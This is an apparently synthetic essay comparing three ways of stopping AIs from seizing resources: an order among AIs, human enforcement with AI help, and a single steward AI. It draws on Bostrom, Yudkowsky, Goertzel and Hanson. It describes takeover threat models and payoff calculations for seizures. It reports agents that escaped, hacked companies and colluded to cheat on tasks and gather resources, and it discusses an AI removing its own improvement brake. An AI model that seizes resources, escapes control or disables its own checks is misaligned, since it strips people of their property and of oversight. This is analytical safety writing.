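# Who Would Stop AIs from Seizing Resources? An Order Among AIs, Human Institutions with AI Help, or a Single Aligned AI

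## The question of who enforces the rules, and three answers

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a computer system that plans and acts in pursuit of a goal, often with little supervision. Today's agents use resources that belong to others, such as a company's servers, a customer's money or a data centre's electricity. If agents become able to take such resources by force or fraud and keep them, something will have to stop them. Writers on the future of AI have proposed three possible enforcers. Many AIs of similar strength might hold one another to a common law that also governs humans. Governments and companies might go on enforcing the law much as they do now, with help from AIs. Or a single AI that values human flourishing might take charge of the world's resources and manage them for people's benefit.

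A *seizure* is when an AI, or a group of AIs, takes control of resources against the will of those who hold them. An *enforcer* is whoever can detect a seizure and has the force to stop or undo it. The three proposals differ over who the enforcer will be and who it should be. These are separate questions, because some people expect a single AI to end up in charge and dread that outcome.

### Why an AI might want what others own

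An AI might seize resources without being greedy or hating people. An AI whose only goal is to prove theorems would prove more of them with more computers, the computers need electricity, and the power stations need land. An AI that searches for antibiotics and one that tries to raise a retailer's sales could use the same computers and land, though their goals are otherwise unrelated. Researchers call this pattern *instrumental convergence*. Agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate goals because some things help with almost any goal.

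*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is one of the fuller statements of the argument. It limits the argument to systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, strategy or persuasion; that make and execute plans; and that understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from holding power over humans. Carlsmith also distinguishes a seizure of power by such systems from an ordinary industrial accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not spread deliberately, whereas an agent with a use for what it has taken will work against the people trying to recover it.

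In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales describes how a goal-driven system might keep acquiring money well past the point at which a person would feel rich, because more money usually serves a goal better than less. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues describe an extreme case that some experts fear, in which an AI covers the surface of the planet with data centres and energy infrastructure.

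This argument has gaps. An AI whose goal is to book one flight by Friday has little use for a second data centre. Training might also leave AIs with firm restrictions on the means they will use. Bales mentions this possibility and guesses that AIs will not seek power without limit. Carlsmith takes the argument seriously but doesn't think it settles the matter. He first put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

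Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet, and by July were hacking other companies. Groups of these agents coordinated to cheat on their tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. This behavior fits the claim that AIs seek resources as a means to other ends, but it is much weaker evidence that their appetite for resources is limitless.

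An AI is *aligned* if it has the goals that its developers or humanity intend it to have, and *misaligned* if it doesn't. Developers and humanity may intend different goals, so an AI that faithfully helps its developer rob everyone else is aligned with the developer but badly misaligned with humanity. If every AI were reliably aligned with humanity, there would be little need for an enforcer, but some may not be.

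An AI that wants resources will not necessarily steal them. Companies want money too, and most of them earn it, partly because someone usually stops or punishes thieves. A warehouse full of computer chips belongs to its owner in the sense that a court would recognise the claim and the police would remove an intruder. If the intruder could defeat the police, the owner would lose the chips despite still having legal title to them.

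Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that the logic of coordination games protects property more than innate human values do. In a coordination game, each party's best choice depends on what it expects the others to choose. An owner has reason to oppose the robbery of a stranger because the robbers may target the owner next, and the rule against robbery holds as long as enough owners expect one another to defend it. If that is right, AIs could uphold property as well as humans do. But the rule would then offer little protection to a party whose support the others don't need.

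Who enforces the rules matters a great deal to people who expect to live off what they own. *Give AIs a stake in the future* assumes that AIs will outcompete humans economically. Humans would then depend on shares in companies or on an income that governments fund by taxing AIs, and both would be worthless if the present system of laws, contracts and property rights didn't survive.

### Three possible enforcers

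In an *AI order*, many AIs enforce rules among themselves, either directly or through courts and police they set up. Such a world is *multipolar*, meaning that several agents have comparable power and none can overrule all the others. To enforce the rules, the AIs that gain from them must together be stronger than any faction that breaks them. Humans take part under these rules. They own things, trade and perhaps vote, but they no longer supply the force behind the law. *Tales of takeover in CCF world*, whose title refers to a compute-centric framework for forecasting AI, imagines AIs that control most of the economy and have many different values, and so find it useful to keep something like capitalism and democracy. They may grow far richer than humans, but they pursue their goals legally. The essay attributes this outcome to "incredible good luck" and doubts that each AI would get one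 vote, because an AI could copy itself to win elections.

Under *human enforcement*, existing governments and firms continue to make and enforce the rules, with help from AIs. They rely on police, armies and courts, on physical control over data centres, and increasingly on AIs that watch other AIs. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists measures of this type: a requirement that AIs follow the law and refuse to assist coups, security strict enough to limit even senior executives' access, military AI from more than one supplier, and oversight by several branches of government. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants AI monitoring to keep people in control, and aligned AIs to stay far enough ahead that misaligned ones can never endanger the world. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, praises Barak's account but objects that it requires a cap on the rate of AI progress,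 which Barak does not know a good way to set or implement.

A *steward AI* is a single AI, built to value human flourishing, that holds final control over resources. It enforces its own rules through a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, traces that phrase to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Humans are beneficiaries who may live very well, but on terms the steward sets. Those terms depend heavily on what its builders tell it to value. One proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have it act on what people would want if they knew more and thought further. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on the choice between one dominant AI and many, argues that if property rights survive at all, they do so "at the whim of the Singleton".

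A *singleton* is a single decision-maker at the top of the world order, whether an AI, a state or a group. A steward AI is one kind, but others are much less friendly. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. If those people acted as one, they would form a singleton without a steward AI.

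People might install a steward AI on purpose. A *handover* is a deliberate decision by humans to give final control to AIs, and by late 2026 people were openly disputing the idea. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses "handoverism" for the belief that humanity should cede control to one all-powerful AI, though a handover could also be to several AIs. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, asks where in the process most of humanity would give its consent. If a steward took control without anyone's consent, that would itself be a seizure, even if the steward behaved well afterwards.

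Different writers proposed these futures separately, and existing comparisons tend to divide the subject differently. Amadori and colleagues sort experts by whether they predict dominance by whoever builds the most advanced AI first, human extinction or permanent disempowerment, or the replacement of human workers in an otherwise familiar world. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* has two categories. Parekh (2026), in a newsletter series on handoverism, gives five answers to who decides, ranging from one AI, through a few laboratories and one or two national governments, to billions.

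One arrangement can also turn into another. A government whose AIs do all the investigating, judging and policing may lose its influence while remaining formally in charge, a process that researchers call gradual disempowerment. An order among AIs might give way to a single AI. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises the possibility that several AIs would jointly build a single successor to represent their combined goals.

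### Three questions for each future

Can the enforcer detect and stop a seizure of resources? Why does it stay loyal to the rules? Why do the rules give humans a share?

Detecting a seizure of resources and stopping it are different abilities. An AI might drain money from thousands of accounts without anyone noticing, or take over a data centre in plain view of authorities too weak to recapture it. Whether an enforcer can stop an AI depends a good deal on the *offence-defence balance*, which compares the resources needed for a successful attack with those needed to defend against it. If an engineered virus is cheap to make and expensive to defend against, an enforcer can be much stronger than its opponent and still fail.

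The loyalty question arises because any enforcer strong enough to stop every seizure could also seize resources itself. Human societies have long faced this problem with their armies. It also applies to the AIs that do a government's monitoring, to the strongest members of an AI order, and most acutely to a steward, which by definition has nobody above it.

Rules that protect AIs from one another can still leave humans out. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* considers whether humans would be safe even if AIs managed to enforce property rights among themselves. AIs could respect one another's property while treating human land as unclaimed. But Bales notes that if some AIs care about human flourishing and others do not, those that care might build institutions that limit what the others can do to people.

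### When a seizure pays

A small calculation connects these questions. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no one should read it as a forecast. Suppose an AI can obey the rules, which is worth V to it, or try to seize everything, which is worth W if the attempt succeeds and nothing if it fails. Call the chance of success p. On average an attempt yields p × W + (1 − p) × 0, so an AI that cares only about the average result gains by seizing when

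p × W > V

or, equivalently, when p is greater than V divided by W. Let W be 100. If obedience is worth 2, the AI gains by seizing as soon as its chance of success exceeds 2%. If obedience is worth 20, the threshold rises to 20%.

Enforcement lowers p, the chance of success, while trade and ownership raise V, the value of obedience. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues for giving AIs some basic legal rights on the grounds that cooperative trade creates immense value over the long run, while violence destroys it. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi adds that AIs with their own property would be more reluctant to undermine the security of property in general. The threshold also depends on W, the value of the whole world to the AI. For an AI with modest needs, W might be only 10, and then even a V of 2 gives a threshold of 20%.

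Punishment can also help if it makes failure worse for the AI than a payoff of zero. With W at 100, V at 2 and a loss of 20 for a failed attempt, the threshold is about 18%. The enforcer would need a way to impose that loss, which may be hard if deletion is the worst it can do and the payoff of zero already represents deletion.

The condition is least reassuring when applied to the enforcer. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage has a p close to 1, so no realistic V will deter it. A steward AI's loyalty therefore has to come from its values. If it sees people's secure ownership of their property as part of a good world, then taking that property is worth less to it than leaving it alone, and W falls below V. The same applies to an AI order whose members could together dispossess humanity at little risk, even though no member could rob another.

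So far we have considered one AI, or one group acting together. Now suppose that 1,000 AIs each make an independent attempt with a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that all of them fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. That chance is about 10% with 100 AIs and above 99% with 5,000.

By the condition above, with W at 100, an AI with so poor a chance gains by trying only if obedience is worth less than 0.1 to it. The thousand AIs would have to get almost nothing from the rules or badly overrate their chances. But at least one success is likely even without such AIs. If fifty AIs each have a 2% chance, which is the threshold for a V of 2, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%.

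Independence is a strong assumption too. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so a defence that stops one may stop them all. They may also find it easier to conspire, in which case the relevant p is the group's.

Large numbers can help the defence as well. *The polarity problem* holds that multipolar outcomes tend to be safer for humanity than outcomes with one dominant agent. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* compares rogue AIs to criminals in a functioning society and argues that a high enough proportion of aligned AIs can contain a rogue and shut it down, unless the offence-defence balance strongly favours attack. Each additional loyal AI therefore lowers p in the calculation for all the others. If attack is easy, though, a single success among the thousand could end the order. A steward AI would eliminate the thousand separate attempts, but its builders would have to get its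 values right the first time, because nobody could correct a misaligned singleton.

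## 2001–2014: One AI built to govern for human good

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out a detailed plan for a steward AI long before anyone could have built one. Yudkowsky wrote it for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He used the term *Friendly AI* for an AI that makes plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people and don't harm them. The AI had to remain friendly however capable it became, so he ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI is too stupid to evade it or believes something false. Such a safeguard might work for a while and then fail completely.

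### One operating system for the Solar System

Yudkowsky expected that the first AI to surpass humans would have to decide how much power to take. He thought it would probably choose to become a "Sysop", a single AI that runs the Solar System much as an operating system runs a computer.

Yudkowsky's argument for a single governing AI, or Sysop, starts from Greg Egan's science-fiction novel *Diaspora*, in which trillions of minds live as software in separate, peaceful communities. Yudkowsky asked what would keep them peaceful. Suppose every AI that passes the human level founds a community with its own rules. If attack is easier than defence, a single aggressor can conquer everyone not already protected by another AI. Yudkowsky compared the wait for such an aggressor to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. If defence is easier than attack, the communities are safe from one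 another, but a ruler can create conscious beings and torture them without anyone outside being able to intervene. A Sysop would prevent both outcomes because every community would run on top of it.

The ace of spades example uses the same arithmetic as the example of a thousand AIs that each have a small chance of seizing resources. Yudkowsky did not consider how many good AIs it would take to contain the aggressor while it was still weak.

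The Sysop would distribute resources as well as guard them. Yudkowsky imagined it offering each of the roughly six billion people then alive one six-billionth of the Solar System. Wealth would not affect anyone's share, since a superintelligent AI would not care "how many green pieces of paper you own". Property rights would hold from then on. Anyone who created a new mind would have to give it a minimum amount of matter, energy and computing power, so that people could not make themselves poor by creating copies and then demand a new division. Owners could use their matter as they liked, but if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the controls would return an error.

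People who preferred to remain biological could stay on Earth. Yudkowsky thought it fair to leave them the planet if their share of humanity at least matched Earth's share of the Solar System's mass. Earth makes up about three millionths of that mass, so 18,000 people out of six billion would have been enough.

Whether this plan includes a seizure depends on who holds what beforehand. Taking Jupiter would not be a seizure, because nobody holds it. But the steward would cancel a person's large fortune without asking, and everyone's new property would rest on a division that the steward had made. Yudkowsky did not treat the scheme as fixed. A Friendly AI, rather than its programmers, would decide whether there was a Sysop, and it would choose that role only if it predicted good results. He also said that he would drop the idea himself if someone showed that the two dangers were unreal or that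 a Sysop wouldn't help.

### How a lead becomes final control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave such arrangements the general name "singleton". In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. It could be a world democracy or a moral code that everyone found it worthwhile to follow and enforce. It could also be a superintelligent machine that people hardly noticed, because it might do no more than enforce a few background conditions such as security.

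Bostrom finds a singleton attractive because it can solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent powers may be unable to solve. Another such problem is that a state or a small group might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to seize enormous resources. A singleton that already existed could prevent that and divide the benefits more fairly.

Such a lead might come from an AI that improves itself. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) gives two reasons why the change could be sudden. First, if the right software arrives late, there may already be plenty of cheap computing power to run it, a situation the paper calls a *computing overhang*, and AIs could soon outnumber people. Second, an AI that is as good as its makers at designing AIs can improve itself, and the improved version can then make further improvements.

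Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, puts this in an equation:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, and dI/dt is how fast it improves. O is "optimisation power", roughly the skill and effort that go into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to make progress. At first, most of the effort comes from human engineers. The *crossover* is the point at which the AI begins to contribute more than everyone else.

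In Bostrom's example, a constant outside effort c doubles the AI's capability, I, every 18 months. This requires the difficulty of improving the AI, R, to be inversely proportional to I, which gives dI/dt = c × I. At the crossover, the AI's own effort equals c, and from then on dI/dt = (c + I) × I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the two after that take about 4.7 and 2.7 months. Within 17.9 months of the crossover, the AI is a thousand times as capable.

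For a would-be steward, the important quantity is its lead over the nearest rival. Under these equations, when the leader reaches a thousand times the crossover level, a rival six months behind has reached only about four times that level. If both instead kept doubling every 18 months, the leader would always be 26% ahead. A six-month lead can therefore mean world domination or a modest commercial advantage, depending on how capability grows. Bostrom offers the equations as an illustration. He says nobody yet knows how recalcitrance behaves around the human level, and he does not rule out a slow takeoff.

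Leads of this length have been common. Bostrom compared when the United States and the Soviet Union acquired six technologies, and found gaps ranging from one month for putting a person into space to about 60 months for missiles with several independently targeted warheads. He then imagines an AI project with a six-month lead that needs nine months to get from the human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The project finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover, and could use that time to disable every competing project. An AI would also be able to keep such a plan secret more easily than a government, since it could be built from parts that have no private interests and no reason to inform on it.

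An agent with the power to dominate the world may not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world, although Bostrom thinks it may have had the means. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, he argues that many of the restraints on people in that position don't apply to artificial systems. For example, most people would refuse to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. An AI that cares only about the average result would be indifferent to that bet, and would accept it if the prize were slightly larger.

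Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted that a leader would get so far. He pointed out in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on this part of the book, that a billion-dollar project whose productivity rose a thousandfold would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant replied that the project needn't out-produce the world if it could steal from it. Christiano answered that it would have to be better at theft than everyone else, and that a firm growing that rich was more likely to have its own assets confiscated by force. He agreed that a very fast jump in ability could give its owner a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but he saw little reason to think AI exceptional without such a jump.

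As this exchange shows, the main assumption is that growth will be so fast that governments don't act in time. The steward's route to power requires this, and in late 2026 people still disagreed about whether it would happen.

The Singularity Institute answered those who would rather not build a steward at all by arguing that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce, given AI's benefits and the competitive edge it offers. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue similarly that even if one team keeps a dangerous AI off the internet, other teams are probably close behind and may be less careful. That claim is compatible with the idea of one project leaving all the others behind only if a short lead is enough.

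### What the steward should want

An AI that controls everything needs instructions about what to do. Yudkowsky distrusted short lists of moral principles because human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and a list of ten commandments would capture at most ten. An AI following such a list might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty if the list left liberty out. A list would also go out of date. Muehlhauser and Bostrom ask what would have happened if the ancient Greeks had built such machines with Greek values as their final goal. They count the prohibition of slavery among the moral advances made since then.

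The alternative in Yudkowsky (2004), *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, is an AI that would work out what humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is and act on it. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. His decision is A, but his *volition* is B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. To *extrapolate* his volition is to predict what he would want if he knew more, thought faster, were more like the person he wishes he were and had grown up further in the company of other people. Humanity's *coherent* extrapolated volition is what people's wishes, predicted in this way, agree on.

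A prediction of what Fred would want deserves less weight if the AI is unsure of it (which Yudkowsky calls "spread"), if Fred wants contradictory things ("muddle"), or if the prediction is so far from Fred's present views that nobody could easily explain it to him ("distance"). Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to make something happen.

An invented case shows what the procedure would have to decide. A valley contains the graves of several families. Of the 100 people in the district, 60 want to flood the valley for a reservoir, ten want to preserve the graves and 30 don't mind. A majority vote would approve the reservoir. The AI would first work out what people would want if they knew more. Suppose 25 of the 60 wrongly believe that the district will run out of water without the reservoir, and would lose interest in it if they knew the truth. Five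 others support it because they hate the families, and would be ashamed of that if they were the people they wish to be. The remaining 30 supporters would enjoy boating on the lake, but would also miss the valley and keep changing their minds.

Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one among 60%. He gives no formula, but the AI could, for example, multiply the number of people by the strength of their wish on a ten-point scale, and halve the result if the wish is muddled. If the boaters' wish has a strength of 4, they score 30 × 4 × ½ = 60. The ten people who want to keep the graves have a wish of strength 9, so they score 90 and the graves stay. If the boaters' wish rises to 7, they score 105 and the valley is flooded.

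Somebody therefore has to decide how to compare the strength of different people's feelings, how heavily to discount a muddled wish, and how far ahead to extrapolate. After another fifty years of imagined reflection, the families might no longer care about graves. If the predicted wishes don't agree, the AI is supposed to leave the matter alone, which in a land dispute amounts to deciding for whoever already holds the valley. Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky came to worry that the weighing rules' built-in demand for compromise would make it too hard for humanity to replace the rules with better ones.

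He hoped that this process would reduce many conflicts, since some rest on factual errors or poor reasoning and others on hatred. The hatreds of two hostile peoples tend to cancel out, while the goodwill of people who care about everybody adds up. But he admitted that this might fail. If 80% of humanity were consistently selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20% from the process.

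Yudkowsky refused to build in a bill of rights to rule that out. He thought that programmers who wrote their own moral views into the system would be taking over the world, and he expected to get at least three rights wrong if he listed ten. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated volition would add its own bill of rights. Until then, a minority could count on keeping its land only if the AI predicted that a wiser humanity would want the minority to keep it.

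### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The builders must finish this work before the AI outgrows them. In 2001 Yudkowsky proposed a simple brake. If an AI normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself in a day, it should stop once 50,000 have accumulated without a programmer's approval, and shut down at 51,000. He called this a makeshift. A more mature AI might remove the brake as a fault in its code, unless it understood and accepted the reason for it.

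Yudkowsky told critics who worried that there would be no second try that the first version needn't be perfect. It had to work well enough to find out what procedure people would prefer, and it could then replace itself. If it couldn't make sense of what humanity wants, it should stop visibly and harmlessly. The programmers might also appoint a "Last Judge", who would see the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. Until the final decision to let the AI run, the programmers could cancel the project but not adjust the result to their taste. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts, because he thought a team choosing among many outcomes would in effect be picking the one it liked.

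The reply helps with unintended gaps in the design, but it helps less with a fault in the part that reads people's wishes. An AI that misjudges what people want will probably also misjudge what they want it to become. The Last Judge could also err. A judge from 1800 might have rejected the America of 2000, since, as Yudkowsky pointed out, most Americans of 1800 would have found much of it horrifying, including interracial marriage.

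Even a small error in the steward's values could last for ever. When an ordinary state adopts a ruinous economic system, rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and ideas from more successful places find their way in. Bostrom observed that a bad singleton would face none of these corrections, because "all the eggs are in one basket". With good enough surveillance and mind control, it might be permanently stable. He suggested that a good singleton could keep a variety of societies going inside it as insurance against stagnation, but that depends on the singleton being good. He still thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form some kind of singleton.

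People who disagreed with the steward would have nobody to appeal to. Yudkowsky thought nobody should believe a human politician who claims to follow Fred's true wishes while Fred protests. He did not apply the same rule to an AI, because humans predict one another badly and have an evolved urge to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good", an urge he saw no reason to expect in a machine. The procedure would also respond to protest, including protest it could foresee. As people grew wiser, their actual votes would gradually replace its predictions.

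Yudkowsky claimed no moral authority for the procedure, so a person who lost a house to it could still think it was wrong. But they would get the house back only if the steward, using its own model of humanity, reached the same conclusion. The economist Robin Hanson preferred to rely on good law rather than shared values.

### Builders who want the best for everyone

A steward for all humanity also needs builders who don't keep it for themselves. Yudkowsky held that the programmers deserve no larger say than anybody else. To defend this view, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were about to build the first superintelligence and sincerely feared making a terrible mistake. It would be useless for an outsider to tell them to adopt the outsider's values. The best advice they might accept would be to include everyone and ask what people would want if they knew more. Yudkowsky concluded that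 he should follow that advice himself.

The argument may work on people who suspect they could be wrong, but it does nothing to stop someone who wants to own the world. Yudkowsky thought that such people, and careless ones, would mostly fail at the technical problem and kill everybody, including themselves. If he was right, the difficulty of the problem offers little protection against them.

The programmers would not necessarily be in charge, either. Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff. He noted that the scientists who built the atomic bomb answered to the US military, which ultimately answered to an electorate of about a tenth of the world's adults. A joint international project would represent more people, but it requires trust. When Ronald Reagan offered to share missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union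 in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev thought the offer was a ruse. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of a later chapter of Bostrom's book, describes a race in which competing builders may all sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Such a race works against the proposal for a single AI that governs for human good, because the more valuable final control is, the less time the builders have to get the AI's values right.

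### A guardian with a smaller job

One response to these difficulties is to have the AI only prevent catastrophes and seizures of resources, and leave humans to decide everything else. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) makes the best-known proposal of this type. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought that nobody had any idea how to build Yudkowsky's Friendly AI, that halting technology was impractical, and that small groups would be able to do more and more damage with fewer resources.

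Goertzel's AI Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, and it would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its work. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly making itself smarter, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Goertzel described its rule as a breathing space in which humanity could grow up, but within 200 years the Nanny would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI, not back to a human government.

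Goertzel wanted the Nanny to help abolish disease and scarcity as well as stop seizures of resources. In a comment on Grace's post, Sebastian Hagen sketched a narrower AI that would let human development continue normally and block only existential catastrophes. If someone secretly built a dangerous rival, this AI would sabotage the project or contain the rival's hardware, without having to attack any people. Humans would still run courts, taxes and elections. Yudkowsky similarly guessed that people would want his system to give civilisation "emergency first aid" and not do humanity's work for it.

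Goertzel acknowledged that setting up a Nanny would take either close cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party acting without permission. He also acknowledged that its builders might secretly program it to obey only them, though he hoped an open, international and democratic project would reduce that danger. It might also misinterpret its goals, including the goal of staying open to correction. He answered only "Oops" to the objection that people might discover a fatal flaw after switching it on and be unable to undo their mistake. He asked critics for an alternative that was less odious and still moderately realistic.

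According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both of the Singularity Institute, suggested that building a safe Nanny AI would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel disagreed. He thought the hardest problem was keeping an AI's goals stable while it redesigns itself into something vastly more intelligent, which a Nanny AI would not do.

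If the hard part is specifying the goals, building a guardian avoids less of the difficulty. The guardian has to distinguish a seizure from a purchase or a tax that the owner resents. It must also decide whether to stop a popular revolution that confiscates land or leave that choice to humans. These are still fewer questions than coherent extrapolated volition raises. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of Yudkowsky's proposal, reserves that target for builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets.

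Although the guardian has a smaller job than a full steward, it needs the same decisive strategic advantage to stop every seizure. If it decided in year 200 that humanity was not yet ready, nobody could make it leave.

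## 2009–2022: Two alternatives, shared law with AIs and human institutions using AI

Both the steward AI and the smaller guardian require one AI to get far ahead of all its rivals. Robin Hanson doubted that any would. In a summary of his views quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he wrote that innovations are usually tiny compared with the world economy, and that growth has therefore been fairly steady. He still expected the economy to begin doubling every few months or faster at some point in the next few centuries, compared with about every fifteen years now. But if thousands of firms speed up together, none gains a decisive strategic advantage. In *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, a podcast with the writer Richard Hanania, Hanson put the chance of something like Yudkowsky's scenario below 1%.

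People who share this doubt still have to explain who will stop AIs from taking resources. Hanson proposed that AIs and humans share a single body of law, which both would have reasons to uphold. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, expected that human institutions could stay in charge and direct AI as a set of services.

### A country to retire in

In October 2009 Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they wanted in the future. Most wanted them short, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. At a workshop that month, about two dozen experts were willing to accept very capable robots but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values. Hanson replied to both groups in *Prefer Law to Values*.

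Hanson thought that if you had to leave your country and choose another, you would look for a place where people paid well for your skills, goods were cheap and nobody was likely to rob or kill you. You would not look for a nation of sickly, stupid people, or choose by reading surveys of the inhabitants' values. If you were retiring, you would worry less about the market for your skills but still want low prices and safety from robbers.

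Hanson argued that while robots are roughly as capable as people, humans should want them to be law-abiding and otherwise as capable as possible, because capable partners make trade more rewarding. Once robots far surpass people, humans would be like retirees. They would have little labour to sell, so they would mainly need the robots to respect their property. They would live on "retirement income" from what they already own, which Hanson expected to buy "a comfortable if not central place" in such a rich world.

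Shared law protects humans only if robots also use it to keep the peace among themselves. Robots could repeal a special statute protecting humans without harming themselves, but weakening the general law of property would put their own belongings at risk.

One reader of the post objected that people who can build robots to obey the law can presumably give them other good values too. But under Hanson's proposal, a robot need not care about the law for its own sake if it expects to lose by breaking it. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects instead that an AI that wanted you to have what you value would do far more for you than one that merely traded with you. That is true if somebody can build such an AI, but shared law is more useful if nobody can, or if people disagree about what it should want.

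### Why the strong might keep the bargain

Many readers asked why robots wouldn't exterminate humans. Hanson answered the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. He argued that short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but they know that blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. Nearly everyone could likewise agree to rob today's retirees, but organising the robbery would take a lot of effort, and the retirees would have to own enough to make it worthwhile. One successful robbery would also make the next one easier to organise, so each robber would have more reason to fear being robbed later. Intended victims who were well integrated into society would hear of the plan early, retaliate against its leaders and suggest somebody else to rob.

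This is the reasoning of Assadi's coordination game. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* adds that a plotter has to recruit most of the powerful agents in secret. Everyone the plotter approaches has a reason to report the plot, since the others may punish those who keep quiet. This doesn't require compassion, and it doesn't matter that humans are weak as long as there are enough powerful agents and none outweighs the rest combined. Three agents that together match everyone else could conspire much more easily than millions could.

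The fear of being next can be put in a simple formula. Suppose humans own a fraction h of all wealth, and the AIs can take it without a fight and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Every AI's holdings grow by a factor of 1/(1 − h). Now suppose that this robbery encourages others, so that each AI has a chance q of losing everything later. Joining the robbery raises an AI's average wealth only if

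(1 − q) / (1 − h) > 1

or, more simply, if q is less than h. If humans own 2% of the world's wealth, a 3% chance of becoming a later victim is enough to deter the AIs. If humans own 60%, the chance would have to exceed 60%. The poorer humans are relative to AIs, the better this argument protects them.

The formula leaves out what the survivors gain from later robberies. If those robberies destroyed no wealth, one AI's loss would be another's gain, and an AI that cared only about its average result would have no reason to fear them. The deterrent therefore works if the AIs dislike risking everything they own, or if later conflicts destroy more than the humans' share was worth.

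AIs might also see robbing humans as a special case. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that a clear line between humans and AIs would help AIs guess which side the others will take and believe that the robberies will stop with humans. In the formula, q would then be close to zero. The essay suggests blurring the line with many kinds of robots and mixtures of human and machine, and it warns strongly against separate legal systems. Hanson gave similar advice in 1994 about uploads, human minds running as software. He wanted them to live, work, borrow and trade among ordinary people, and he thought it unwise to banish them to space, tax them especially heavily or own them as slaves.

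Human history is weak evidence that law would protect people from uncaring AIs. Retirees are safe today, but the reason may be that most people feel sorry for the old, rather than the law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* proposes a better test, the treatment of people whom the majority would happily rob, such as hated minorities. It suggests, without citing research, that they usually fare better than they would without law. One of Hanson's readers replied that genocides have not been rare in the past 200 years.

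### Living on capital in the age of em

In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines an economy in which AIs do most human work and nearly all humans are retired, living on their investments. The AIs are brain emulations, or *ems*. Someone scans a human brain, runs a model with the same connections on a fast computer, trains it for a job and copies it a million times. Hanson explained in a talk on the book that ems' wages fall to subsistence level because copies are cheap. The economy may double every month.

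A woman who retires with $100,000 in a fund that grows as fast as such an economy, and who spends very little, would have about $410 million after a year of monthly doublings. If her fund doubled only every two months, she would have $6.4 million. She would be much richer than before, but her share of the world's wealth would have fallen to one sixty-fourth of what it was, and she might no longer be able to afford land near a city of ems. Her neighbour, who lived on wages and saved nothing, would have no capital to grow. Secure property rights would not help him, so somebody would have to give him a share of the capital or of the taxes on it.

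The economist Bryan Caplan doubted that the ems would leave the retirees alone. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he pointed out that ems live through years in a single day, so a small risk of conflict in each em generation becomes a very high risk in each human generation. If ems run a thousand times faster than people, a 25-year human generation spans 1,000 em generations. A one in 10,000 risk of conflict per em generation then adds up to about 10%, and a one in 1,000 risk to 63%.

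But Hanson thought the age of em might last only a year or two before something else replaced it. That is 40 to 80 em generations, over which the one in 1,000 risk per generation adds up to between 4% and 8%. This total is less alarming, though humans would also have to survive whatever came next.

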